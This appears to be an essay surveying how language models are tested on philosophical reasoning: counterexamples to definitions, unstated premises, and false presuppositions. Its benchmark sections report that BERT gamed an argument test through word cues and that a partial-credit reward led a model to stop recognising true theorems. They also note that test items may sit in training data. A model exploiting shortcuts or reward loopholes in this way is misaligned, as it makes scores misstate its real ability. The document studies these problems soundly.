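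The new cases should separate features that usually go together. Many wrong acts are both harmful and taboo, so a definition of wrongness based on either feature would fit most of them. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* presented GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 with harmless taboo acts that people strongly condemn.

Two controls would help a tester find the source of a low score. If the second copy still does badly when given a definition known to work, the problem is in classification. If the model matches people's verdicts well when given the stories in ordinary words without a definition, it can recognise lies but can't say what they have in common, which is also true of many people. Neither Drucker and Mahowald nor Mancoridis and colleagues scored definitions this way.

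### Models' verdicts and people's

Models can match people's verdicts on well-known cases without responding to the features that matter to people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed that four models rated 30 moral scenarios much as people do, then changed a few words in the scenarios. People thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. Newer models may well do better.

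In one of Drucker and Mahowald's cases, children play make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five human raters said that this isn't a game. Claude Opus 4.5 classified it as one, appealing to ordinary usage, psychologists and game theorists. The fifth rater found the model's view plausible, and the fact that people talk about "games of make-believe" counts in its favour. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* explores how models' responses to thought experiments might be useful to philosophers even if they don't predict what people would say.

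### When people disagree

All of this treats people's verdicts as a standard, but people often disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy*, experimental philosophers study such disagreements, typically by asking people without philosophical training about short stories based on thought experiments. Their best-known example concerns knowledge. Suppose a woman believes it is three o'clock because a clock shows that time. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers would say she doesn't *know* what time it is. Such cases are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used two of them in 1963 to argue against the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

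In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students of East Asian and South Asian background often disagreed with philosophers about a Gettier case. If verdicts depend on a person's culture, it's unclear why Western philosophers' verdicts should decide what knowledge is. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that verdicts on moral dilemmas also depended on the order in which the dilemmas were presented, even among professional philosophers.

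One reply is that verdicts vary less than these results suggest. Later studies mostly failed to reproduce the cultural difference, and Nagel, San Juan and Mar report in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs* that ordinary people also tend to deny knowledge in Gettier cases. But *Knowledge judgments in “Gettier” cases* (2016) concludes that philosophers were only partly right about how people judge these cases. Philosophers call many different kinds of case “Gettier cases”, and people readily attribute knowledge in some of them.

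Another reply is that trained philosophers judge cases better than other people do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's result weakens this reply, because the order of the cases shouldn't affect an expert's judgment. A third reply is that disagreement can be informative. If competent speakers disagree about whether a case is a lie, the concept may be vague about that case, and a good analysis should be vague about it too. Or the speakers may mean different things by the word, and each meaning needs its own analysis.

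Disagreement also limits what a tester can put in an answer key. Drucker and Mahowald's raters were a philosopher, a linguist and three philosophy graduate students, and any two of them agreed on whether a counterexample was valid in only 57% to 78% of cases. One counterexample challenged the definition of accusing someone as saying that they did something wrong. In it, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample, one thought the mother was making an accusation, and one found the definition ambiguous. It would be unfair to mark a model wrong for agreeing with any of them.

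Testers would do better to include hard cases and record how people's verdicts divide, so that a model gets credit for recognising that a case is disputed. Using only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, however they are worded or ordered, would make the marking reliable, but good and mediocre analyses might get the same score, since they tend to differ over the hard cases. The verdicts have to come from actual people. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, found that when language models simulate individual philosophers, much of the variety in real philosophers' views disappears.

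A tester who supplies the definition can avoid most of these problems for classifying, producing and repairing. If the supplied definition of lying includes misleading someone with a true statement, then such a statement counts as a lie in the test, whatever people would ordinarily call it. This doesn't help with testing whether a system can define an everyday concept, because people's verdicts are the main evidence for such a definition.

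## Finding counterexamples to a definition

A definition of the form "x is F if and only if x meets condition C" combines two claims: everything that meets C is F, and everything that is F meets C. The definition is too broad if something meets C without being F, and too narrow if something is F without meeting C. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern that both kinds of counterexample fit: given a claim that whatever meets conditions H also has property P, a counterexample is anything that meets H and lacks P.

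One counterexample is enough to refute a definition, because a definition is meant to cover every case. Philosophers can use invented stories as counterexamples because a definition of knowledge, for example, should hold in every possible situation, including ones that nobody has ever been in. By contrast, only an actual coin could refute "all the coins in this drawer are silver".

### Gettier's case

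Under the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) argues that this definition is too broad.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, but he doesn't know either fact. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has strong evidence for it. Yet he doesn't seem to know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and he was relying on the coins in Jones's.

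Gettier states two assumptions before he gives the case. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is when he believes that Jones will get the job. The other is that if a person is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, they are justified in believing the second too. Someone could avoid the counterexample by counting a belief as justified only when the evidence guarantees it is true, but then people would know very little.

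### What a good counterexample needs

A counterexample has to meet the definition's conditions if it is meant to show that the definition is too broad, as Smith's belief does, and fail them if it is meant to show that the definition is too narrow. Models can get this wrong. In one of the chains that Drucker and Mahowald ran, the definition of a neighbour required close proximity, and Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a rural family's nearest neighbour might live two miles away. The human raters rejected this objection because two miles can be close in the countryside, so the definition already covers this neighbour. Opus also rejected it when acting as the judge.

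The case must also be coherent. A story in which Smith knows that Jones will get the job, but Smith gets it instead, describes an impossible situation, because nobody can know something false.

Finally, the verdict should be clear to people who haven't settled the disputed question. Suppose someone objects that Smith can't know who will get a job next week, however good his evidence is, because knowledge requires certainty. This objection assumes a rival definition, so it gives a defender of justified true belief no reason to change their mind. Gettier's case is stronger because many people who found the definition attractive also agreed that Smith doesn't know.

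A case can pass all these tests and still be unimportant, so Drucker and Mahowald had raters score each counterexample's importance from 1 (a trivial edge case) to 5 (one that reveals a fundamental flaw). A good counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy the game. It counts against the definition's central idea, and changing a few words would not fix the definition.

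### Two directions of attack on one definition

One definition of lying, close to one in the Oxford English Dictionary, is "to say something false in order to deceive". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, but tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. By chance, Gris is there. Ibbieta seems to have lied even though what he said was true.

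The encyclopedia also describes a witness at a violent criminal's trial who gives untruthful evidence out of fear and doesn't intend anyone to believe him. Like the student who denied cheating to the dean, he seems to lie without trying to deceive anybody.

To show that the definition is too broad, we need a case where someone says something false in order to deceive but doesn't lie. In one such case, adapted from an old joke, Pavel and Trofim are travelling by train, and Pavel believes the train goes to Pinsk. He tells Trofim so, expecting Trofim to distrust him and conclude that it goes to Minsk. But Pavel has misread the timetable, and the train goes to Minsk.

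| Case | Says something false? | Aims to deceive? | Seems to be a lie? | Problem with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibbieta | No | Yes | Yes | Too narrow |
| The frightened witness | Yes | No | Yes | Too narrow |
| Pavel | Yes | Yes | No | Too broad |

### How a defender can reply

A defender of the definition can deny that Ibbieta lied. Some philosophers think a lie has to be false, and they can say that he tried to lie and failed. They then have to explain why so many people would call him a liar.

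Another option is to revise the definition. If we replace "false" with "believed to be false", Ibbieta's statement counts as a lie and Pavel's doesn't. It's a good sign that one small change fixes both a case the definition wrongly excluded and one it wrongly included. But the change doesn't fix the problem of the witness. Some philosophers drop the requirement of deception and say instead that a liar vouches for the truth of something they believe to be false. Jennifer Lackey keeps a weaker requirement, which the witness meets because he conceals what he saw, and concealing information is enough. Fallis (2015) argues that lies like his are not deceptive in any plausible sense.

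Krstić (2021) continues the dispute with a story about Pinocchio. A murderer, Tony, is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police come to the door. Pinocchio wants to give Tony away without Tony noticing. He knows that the police, unlike Tony, know how his nose behaves. So he tells them that Tony isn't there, expecting them to see his nose grow and work out the truth. Krstić designed the case so that Pinocchio doesn't intend to deceive the police in any sense.

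A defender can still reply that Pinocchio does want to mislead Tony about whose side he is on, and that on one definition in the encyclopedia it is enough to intend to deceive somebody within hearing. The story may also assume what it is supposed to show. In Krstić's version the nose grows when Pinocchio forms the intention to lie, but anyone who thinks that lying requires an intention to deceive the police will say that he does not intend to lie, so his nose should not grow. The story would avoid this problem if his nose grew whenever he was about to say something he believed to be false.

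A defender can also narrow the concept just to keep the counterexample out. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described this move in *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary classroom discussion of Euler's formula for polyhedra. According to the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student brings up a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student replies that this isn't a polyhedron and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it.

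Lakatos called this monster-barring. Answering the witness case with "by *lying* I mean the kind that is meant to deceive" is monster-barring too. A legitimate revision has some reason behind it besides the counterexample. The change to "believed to be false" has such a reason, because we blame liars for their insincerity, and whether a statement turns out to be true can be a matter of luck.

### Scoring several rounds with an invented concept

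A counterexample is often easier to check than to find, because finding one can mean searching through many possible situations, while checking it means looking at only one. Gettier cited recent books by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer that defended versions of the definition, yet his case takes only a minute or two to follow. A tester also doesn't need a list of correct answers, which is useful because a bad definition usually has many counterexamples.

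A model may remember the counterexamples to famous definitions, so a tester can invent a concept instead. For example, in a village where some people owe others money and everyone either trusts or distrusts each of the others, a villager is a *dresk* if nobody who distrusts them owes them money. The tester then proposes other definitions of a dresk. For each one, the model has to describe a village where the definition wrongly includes or excludes someone, or answer that no such village exists.

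| Round | Proposed definition: a villager is a dresk if and only if ... | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | somebody who trusts them owes them money | A villager with one trusting and one distrusting debtor (too broad), or a villager with no debtors (too narrow) |
| 2 | they have at least one debtor, and all their debtors trust them | A villager with no debtors |
| 3 | every debtor they have, if they have any, trusts them | None, because the definition is correct |

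A short program can check each answer by applying the original rule and the proposed definition to the village. The first two rounds measure whether the model finds real faults, and the third measures whether it reports faults that don't exist. Every model gets the same three definitions, so a bad revision in one round can't affect the next.

The tester could also test revision by having the model write a new definition as a formula after each counterexample. A program could compare the formula with the rule in all 4,096 possible villages of three people. This would catch a revision that handles the latest counterexample but gets an earlier case wrong. The model couldn't dismiss a counterexample by monster-barring, because the rule already fixes who counts as a villager.

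Real tests should use more complicated rules than this, with gaps that are harder to see. They would still measure only part of the skill, because the model never has to judge whether something is intuitively a dresk, as it would have to when testing a definition of lying.

### Results from code and mathematics

Researchers have mostly tested the search for counterexamples on tasks where a program can check the answer. Sinha and colleagues gave models 324 faulty programs submitted to programming contests and asked for an input on which each program would give the wrong output. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of five models from 2024 and early 2025, succeeded for 8.6% of the programs when given no worked examples. Its contest rating implied that it could solve about 49% of the same contest problems from scratch. Seeing a correct program raised its score to only 9.3%.

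The gap partly reflects how Sinha and colleagues chose the programs. They favoured ones that had passed many of the contest's own tests and removed those that random inputs could easily break. The remaining faults were well hidden, so a low score on them doesn't show that finding faults is generally harder than writing programs.

*One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CounterMATH, a benchmark built from university textbooks, with 1,216 statements that a model has to judge true or false. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, scoring 60.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives true and false statements equal weight. It used examples in 55.8% of its answers. CounterMATH is a weak test of finding counterexamples, because most of the statements are true. A valid counterexample could also lose marks for being different from the textbook's, because GPT-4o judged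 whether a model's examples matched the textbook's reasoning.

In 2026 two groups made the checking stricter. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, translated 1,058 CounterMATH problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. The best existing model they tested, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 127 at the first attempt, and a model they trained solved 222, or 21%. Each answer needed a complete formal proof, so some failures may have come from writing the proof rather than finding a counterexample. The researchers say the model writing the proofs often didn't use the counterexample it had been given.

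They also found an easy way to make new problems by dropping a condition from a proven theorem. "No even number greater than 2 is prime" is true, but without "greater than 2" it is false, and the counterexample is 2. This method produced about 575,000 candidate problems, though some have no counterexample because the dropped condition wasn't needed. A tester could produce flawed definitions of an invented concept in the same way, by leaving out part of the rule.

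*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make 4,707 false conjectures in algebra and real analysis, each with its own program for checking answers. A model has to supply only a counterexample, not a proof. Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families solved between 42% and 58% of the 201 test items on the first attempt. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 97.7% of them. But the test items came from conjectures for which Gemini 3.1 Pro had already found a counterexample, so the hardest conjectures are probably missing.

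The same study shows that training a model only on false statements can make it worse at recognising true ones. Zouak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate worked counterexamples to false conjectures. Its success at finding counterexamples rose from 30% to 35%, which could be chance. But when they gave it true theorems in the same format, the share it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero. When asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, it called 70% of them false. It tried to refute one true theorem, about sequences of functions, with a textbook example that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

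Zouak and colleagues then trained the model further by trial and error. When they rewarded any example that violated a conjecture's conclusion, whether or not it met the other conditions, the model found valid counterexamples to 50% of the false conjectures and recognised 65% of the true theorems. When they also gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, it found just as many counterexamples but recognised only 34% of the true theorems. With partial credit, even an example that didn't violate the conclusion earned a higher reward than answering that there was no counterexample. The two versions would have scored about the same on a test with no true theorems.

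### Definitions of everyday concepts

Sinha and colleagues called in 2025 for tests based on claims in ordinary language. Drucker and Mahowald's study of 20 concepts appears to be the only direct test so far on the kind of definition that philosophers discuss. Five human raters judged 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5 and accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60% of the same cases. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a rater and Opus, the human rejected the case and Opus accepted it.

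By Opus's own lenient standard, 69% of its counterexamples to the simple starting definitions were valid, but from the sixth round on, only 17% to 30% were. Letting it see all the earlier rounds made almost no difference. Part of the drop may be due to the instructions, which required a counterexample every time, even if the model couldn't find a good one. It's also hard to say how bad 32% is, because nobody gave people the same task.

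A counterexample in philosophy, as in mathematics, has to meet the conditions and break the conclusion. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on research conjectures, reviewers can call a counterexample verified, invalid or inconclusive, but they can't call it invalid just because the model's derivation contains a mistake. This rule would also suit philosophy, since a case can be good even if the model explains it badly.

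A program can compute whether 2 is prime but not whether Ibbieta lied, and people sometimes disagree about such cases. So when human raters reject a model's counterexample, the model may have built the case badly, or built it well and judged it differently from them. Testers could distinguish these explanations by also testing the model on invented concepts. If it does well on those but badly on lying or games, it can probably construct counterexamples and is more likely to have trouble judging what counts as a lie or a game.

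## Finding the unstated premises of an argument

People seldom state everything that their arguments rely on. Someone might say, "A doctor who prescribes a placebo deceives a patient in order to make them feel better, so doctors shouldn't prescribe placebos." (A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill.) To reconstruct the argument, we first put it in premise-conclusion form:

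1. A doctor who prescribes a placebo deceives a patient in order to make them feel better.
2. So doctors should not prescribe placebos.

Next we look for the gap between the premise, which describes what some doctors do, and the conclusion, which is about what doctors should do. Finally, we add the weakest plausible premise that closes the gap, which here is probably "Doctors should not deceive patients to make them feel better." If this and the stated premise are both true, the conclusion must be true.

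Writing out an argument's missing premise makes it easier to see which premise an objection challenges. For example, "Doctors shouldn't prescribe placebos, because that requires deceiving patients" depends on the unstated premise that deceiving patients is wrong. The objection "Placebos can work even when patients know what they are taking" challenges the stated premise, while "There's nothing wrong with a kind lie" challenges the unstated one.

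### A premise that always closes the gap

Adding the premise "If the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid. Here it would be "If a doctor who prescribes a placebo deceives a patient in order to make them feel better, then doctors should not prescribe placebos." This is also the weakest premise that makes the argument valid, because every other such premise entails it. If the stated premises P and an added premise Q together entail the conclusion C, then Q alone entails "if P, then C".

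The premise "If placebos deceive patients, doctors shouldn't prescribe them" doesn't explain why deception counts against placebos. A premise of the same form would make even "Today is Tuesday, so doctors shouldn't prescribe placebos" valid. A more informative premise, such as "Doctors shouldn't deceive patients," also applies to other cases, where people can check whether they accept it. It implies, for example, that a doctor shouldn't comfort a frightened patient by saying that a risky operation is safe.

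Readers also follow a principle of charity, interpreting an argument in the strongest form its wording allows, with premises its author would plausibly accept. The premise "Nobody should ever deceive anyone" is informative and makes the conclusion follow, but it implies that surprise parties are wrong, which the speaker probably doesn't believe.

A reader can be too charitable when supplying a missing premise. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an online commenter who argued that marijuana isn't a gateway drug because milk isn't one, even though most people drink milk as children. The argument needs the unstated premise that milk is similar to marijuana. That premise is terrible, but a reader who replaced it with a more sensible one would be inventing a different argument.

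### The negation test

We can test whether an argument needs a premise by denying the premise and seeing whether the argument still works. Suppose deception is sometimes fine, perhaps when planning a party. The case against placebos is unaffected, so it doesn't need the premise that nobody should ever deceive anyone. But if doctors may deceive patients to make them feel better, the fact that placebos involve such deception is no longer a reason against them.

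The test requires the exact negation of the premise. The negation of "doctors should never deceive patients" is "doctors may sometimes deceive patients", not "doctors may always deceive patients". Someone could allow a doctor to tell a comforting lie to a dying patient and still object to placebos, but they would then have to say what makes placebos different, which the original argument doesn't do. The test also can't rule out the uninformative conditional, because denying it means accepting that placebos deceive patients and that doctors may prescribe them anyway.

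| Candidate premise | Closes the gap? | Does denying it wreck the argument? | Gives a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If placebos involve this deception, doctors should not prescribe them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody should ever deceive anyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doctors should not deceive patients in order to make them feel better | Yes | Yes, unless placebos are a special case | Yes |
| Most patients dislike being deceived | No | No | Only part of one |

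The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, has separate questions about the middle two columns. Some ask which assumption an argument requires, and others ask which would guarantee the conclusion. "Nobody should ever deceive anyone" would be a right answer to the second kind of question and a wrong answer to the first. A model that confuses the two kinds of assumption could do well on one kind of question and badly on the other, and a single score for "assumption questions" would hide the problem.

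### Choosing between two premises

Habernal and colleagues based a test on an idea close to the negation test. The test uses arguments from readers' comments on New York Times debates. One commenter argued that it should be illegal to declaw cats, because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. Paid online workers first wrote a premise that would make the same reason support the opposite conclusion, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". The workers then changed that premise as little as possible to make it support the original conclusion, which gave "most house cats face enemies". The test gives a system the reason, the conclusion and both premises, and the system has to choose the premise that makes the reason support the conclusion. The test has 1,970 items.

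In a 2018 contest, all but one system scored below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A year later, Google's language model BERT reached 77% in its best run. This was close to the 79.8% average for people without training, so the task seemed nearly solved.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) showed that BERT had learned to use word cues. In 64% of the items, only one of the two premises contained the word "not", and that premise was the right answer 61% of the time. Other common words were weaker cues. When Niven and Kao removed the reasons and conclusions and trained BERT on the premises alone, it still reached 71% accuracy.

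They removed the cues by adding a mirror image of each item. In one original item, the conclusion is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the right premise is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. In the mirror image, the conclusion is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the right premise is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each premise is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't pick the right one from its wording alone. On the new test, BERT's best score fell from 77% to 53%, and its average was 50%.

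Newer models do much better on the original items. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collected 46 argumentation tasks, including this one, and tested eleven models on them. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored an F1 of 0.908 on choosing the premise when given four solved examples. For a two-way choice like this, F1 is usually close to the share of correct answers. Word cues are less likely to explain this score than they were to explain BERT's. BERT learned the cues from 1,210 training items, and four examples can hardly teach a model that "not" tends to mark the right answer. But the items have been online for years, so Llama may have been trained on them. The mirrored items would have been a better choice, though they have been public since 2019.

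When Ajjour and colleagues told Llama to think step by step, its score dropped from 0.908 to 0.549. The drop probably came from how the test was run rather than from worse judgement. They limited the length of Llama's reasoning and substituted a random answer whenever they couldn't find one in the output, and Llama sometimes ignored the required answer format when it reasoned step by step.

Other tasks in ArgBench bear less directly on missing premises. One asks which standard pattern an argument follows, which often indicates what is missing. An appeal to authority, for example, assumes that the authority is reliable. After seeing solved examples, the three models that Ajjour and colleagues examined closely scored only between 0.23 and 0.26 on this task. Another task is to sort fallacies into 13 types, and the best score was 0.514. But some of the answers marked wrong are debatable. One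 item argues that there must be objective right and wrong, because otherwise how could you say that torturing babies for fun "could ever be right"? The answer key calls this an appeal to emotion. Llama was marked wrong for calling it a false dilemma, even though its explanation identified an unstated premise, that anyone who rejects objective morality must accept torture.

ArgBench also asks models to write missing premises themselves, but scores each answer by its similarity to a reference answer. Such measures can give a high score to a premise that means the opposite of the reference, because two opposite sentences can share nearly all their words, as "most house cats face enemies" and "most house cats don't face enemies" do. Across all the writing tasks, the eleven models' average scores ranged only from 0.79 to 0.87.

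### Reconstructing arguments from moral philosophy

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues published a more direct test in July 2026. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, they gave twelve models arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. In a companion paper, *Position* (2026), they explain that they test reconstruction because most tests of moral reasoning check whether a model's values resemble people's. A model that cares about honesty might match people's verdicts on placebos without being able to derive them from any principle. It might also correctly derive a verdict from a theory that most people reject.

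Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted the arguments and rewrote them as explicit premises and conclusions. Expert reviewers then removed about a third of them, for example because the premises didn't justify the conclusion. Each remaining argument produced up to two questions. In a forward question, the tested model gets the passage and the premises and has to identify the conclusion. In a backward question, it gets the passage and the conclusion and has to identify the premises. The amount of text provided varied from the relevant paragraph alone to the whole article.

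Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each answer with the key. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match a claim in the key, and recall is the share of the key's claims that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that lists four conclusions, one of which is right, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4.

Averaged over three runs, the twelve models' scores ranged from 0.39 (DeepSeek-R1) to 0.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Every model did better on backward questions than on forward ones, by about 0.08 on average. Giving the models help beyond the relevant paragraph made little difference.

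Backward questions mostly don't test the skill of finding unstated premises, because the prompt asks for premises "based directly on the text". There are partial exceptions, such as an argument that deception and promise-breaking are wrong even when they cause no pain, because they cause false beliefs and false belief is bad in itself. The answer key also lists the general principle that acts with intrinsically bad effects are wrong unless something overrides this. The passage relies on this principle without stating it so generally, much as the placebo argument relies on a principle about deceiving patients.

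### How much of the gap came from format

To see why the scores were so low, Kierans and colleagues read the working of Claude Opus 4.5. It hadn't refused to discuss the theories, though they had suspected it might. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the answer key had only one. They also split combined claims. A model that wrote "deception is wrong" and "breaking promises is wrong" as two conclusions could score zero, because neither matched the key's single claim about both. Sometimes a model's conclusion was more general than the one in the key.

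Kierans and colleagues then ran three follow-ups on five models, most of them newer: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The first changed the output format. Telling models how many premises to give had the largest effect on backward questions, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.510 to 0.662 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.519 to 0.679. Asking for only the most likely conclusion on forward questions raised GPT-5.1 to 0.667, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.200 because one wrong guess now scored zero.

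The second removed the passage from the forward questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained between 0.13 and 0.27, GPT-5.1 rose from 0.544 to 0.679 when the prompt named the theory, and the Claude models changed little. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned these well-known arguments and that the passage sometimes interferes with their answers. But the prompt still included the premises, and a reader who had never seen the argument might work out the conclusion from those alone. Testing the models on newly written arguments would show whether they recall the conclusion or work it out.

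The third added a short explanation of what counts as an argument, including that the conclusion need not appear word for word in the passage. When the prompt also named the theory, this explanation raised the scores of three models by 0.07 to 0.11, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's score stayed about the same.

The fairest estimate of the effect of format comes from giving all five models the same improved prompt, which explained the scoring and, on backward questions, gave the number of premises. Their average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58, about a seventh of the way to a perfect score. When Kierans and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model after seeing the results, the scores were between 0.65 and 0.68, roughly a third of the way, but choosing prompts like this exaggerates the gain.

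Even the gain of 0.07 isn't purely a matter of format, because the number of premises is a real hint that someone reading an argument in a newspaper doesn't get. But the improved prompt didn't fix the problem of split claims, so the scoring may still have hidden some of the models' ability. It's also unclear whether a score of 1 is a realistic target, since no human experts took the test. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52.

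Format accounts for more of the differences between models. When each model was given its best prompt, all five scored within 0.035 of one another. But when they were all given the same improved prompt, GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09, mostly because it scored 0.73 on forward questions while the others scored about 0.44 to 0.52. Part of this lead could come from the judge, which Kierans and colleagues chose for how well it marked answers by one OpenAI model and one Qwen model. The judge may be less accurate on answers written in other styles.

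*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines another major test of moral reasoning on which models scored low, and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about what they can do.

### When several reconstructions are defensible

The placebo argument has at least one other good reconstruction. The speaker may object to deception only because it damages patients' trust. The argument would then need two unstated premises: that deceiving patients to make them feel better damages their trust in medicine more than it helps them, and that doctors should not do anything that damages this trust more than it helps patients. The original sentence doesn't show which reading the speaker intended.

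If the answer key had only one reconstruction, the other would count as a mistake. If the key pooled all three premises, a model that gave only the principle about deceiving patients would have a precision of 1 but a recall of one third, for an F1 of 0.5, even though it had completed the argument. It would be better to compare the answer with each reconstruction separately and keep the highest score. The principle alone would then score 1, and the claim about damaged trust alone would score 0.67, since the second reconstruction also needs a principle about what doctors should do.

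Keys can also include claims that an argument doesn't need. Kierans and colleagues print a virtue ethics argument which concludes that cultivating virtues that benefit oneself isn't inherently selfish. The first premise in the key only reports the objection that virtue ethics is selfish. The argument would be just as strong if nobody had ever raised this objection, so the claim fails the negation test. A model that sensibly left it out would still score lower on recall.

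Human raters can accept reconstructions that nobody anticipated. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini reconstruct 42 short arguments from a textbook, adding unstated premises where needed. Two raters compared the results with the textbook's diagrams but could accept other interpretations. They gave the added premises an average score of 2.86 out of 3, and their scores were identical 95% of the time.

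One of the arguments was David Hume's case that nobody can prove that any being exists. Hume says that nothing we can *distinctly* conceive implies a contradiction, and that whatever we conceive as existing we can also conceive as not existing. The system added the premise that when we conceive of a being as not existing, we do so distinctly. The argument needs this premise, because if we could conceive of a being's non-existence only in a confused way, Hume's first claim wouldn't apply. The argument is famous, though, so a model may have been trained on text that discusses this gap.

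The system's other additions were less impressive. For an argument about the causes of the universe, it added the same premise twice in identical words. For an argument that God must inspire beavers to build dams, it added two versions of the claim that if nature and culture can't explain an animal's behaviour, divine inspiration does. Both versions mostly just restate the argument's own inference as an "if" sentence. Pirozelli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce trivial premises and that its output varied considerably from run to run.

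A tester could make the scoring stricter by taking a complete argument and deleting one premise. The deleted premise is one correct answer, and raters can accept others that close the gap, pass the negation test and say more than "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". As with other planted faults, each item also needs a sound version. Here that is the complete argument, for which the correct answer is that no premise is missing.

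## Detecting false presuppositions in questions

Questions, like arguments, can rely on unstated claims. A search engine user typed "Where was the Titanic built Southampton", apparently believing that the ship was built in Southampton. It was built at a shipyard in Belfast, so no place in Southampton can be the right answer. A good reply would correct the mistake and then say where the shipyard was.

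### What a presupposition is

In 1950 P. F. Strawson argued that someone who says "The king of France is wise" when France has no king says nothing true or false, because the question of whether the king is wise doesn't arise. On his account, a sentence presupposes a claim if the claim has to be true for the sentence to be either true or false. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1905 that a sentence like this asserts both that France has exactly one king and that he is wise, which would make it false.

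In the 1970s the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker applied the idea to speakers instead of sentences. A speaker presupposes whatever they expect everyone in the conversation to take for granted already, which is called the common ground. This definition covers more cases than Strawson's. Someone who asks how long to fry the mushrooms they picked this morning presumably assumes that the mushrooms are edible, though no word in the question indicates this. But the broader definition also makes presuppositions harder to identify. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a dataset of questions from Reddit, acknowledges that whether something counts as a presupposition is inherently debatable.

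Many presuppositions come from particular words, which linguists call triggers. The last two examples in the table are translated from *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), a study of loaded political questions.

| Trigger | Question | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| stop | Has the bakery stopped selling rye bread? | The bakery used to sell rye bread |
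| the | Is the king of France wise? | France has a king |
| why | Why did the bakery close? | The bakery closed |
| find out | Has Thomas found out that Anna skipped school? | Anna skipped school |
| again | Did Anna skip school again? | Anna had skipped school before |

A presupposition usually survives when we negate a sentence or turn it into a question. "The bakery has stopped selling rye bread", "The bakery hasn't stopped selling rye bread" and "Has the bakery stopped selling rye bread?" all suggest that it used to sell rye bread. Ordinary consequences don't survive these changes. "The bakery sells rye bread" implies that it sells bread, but its negation, "The bakery doesn't sell rye bread", does not.

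The test needs some care with "why" questions, because "Why didn't the bakery close?" presupposes the opposite of "Why did the bakery close?" We can avoid this problem by putting the question inside a statement and negating the statement instead. "Anna knows why the bakery closed" and "Anna doesn't know why the bakery closed" both presuppose that it closed.

### Accommodation

Suppose a colleague says, "I have to leave early to pick up my sister." If you didn't know he had a sister, you would probably just accept that he does. In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis called this "accommodation". It saves time, since people would otherwise have to announce every fact before relying on it. But it also lets false claims enter a conversation unexamined.

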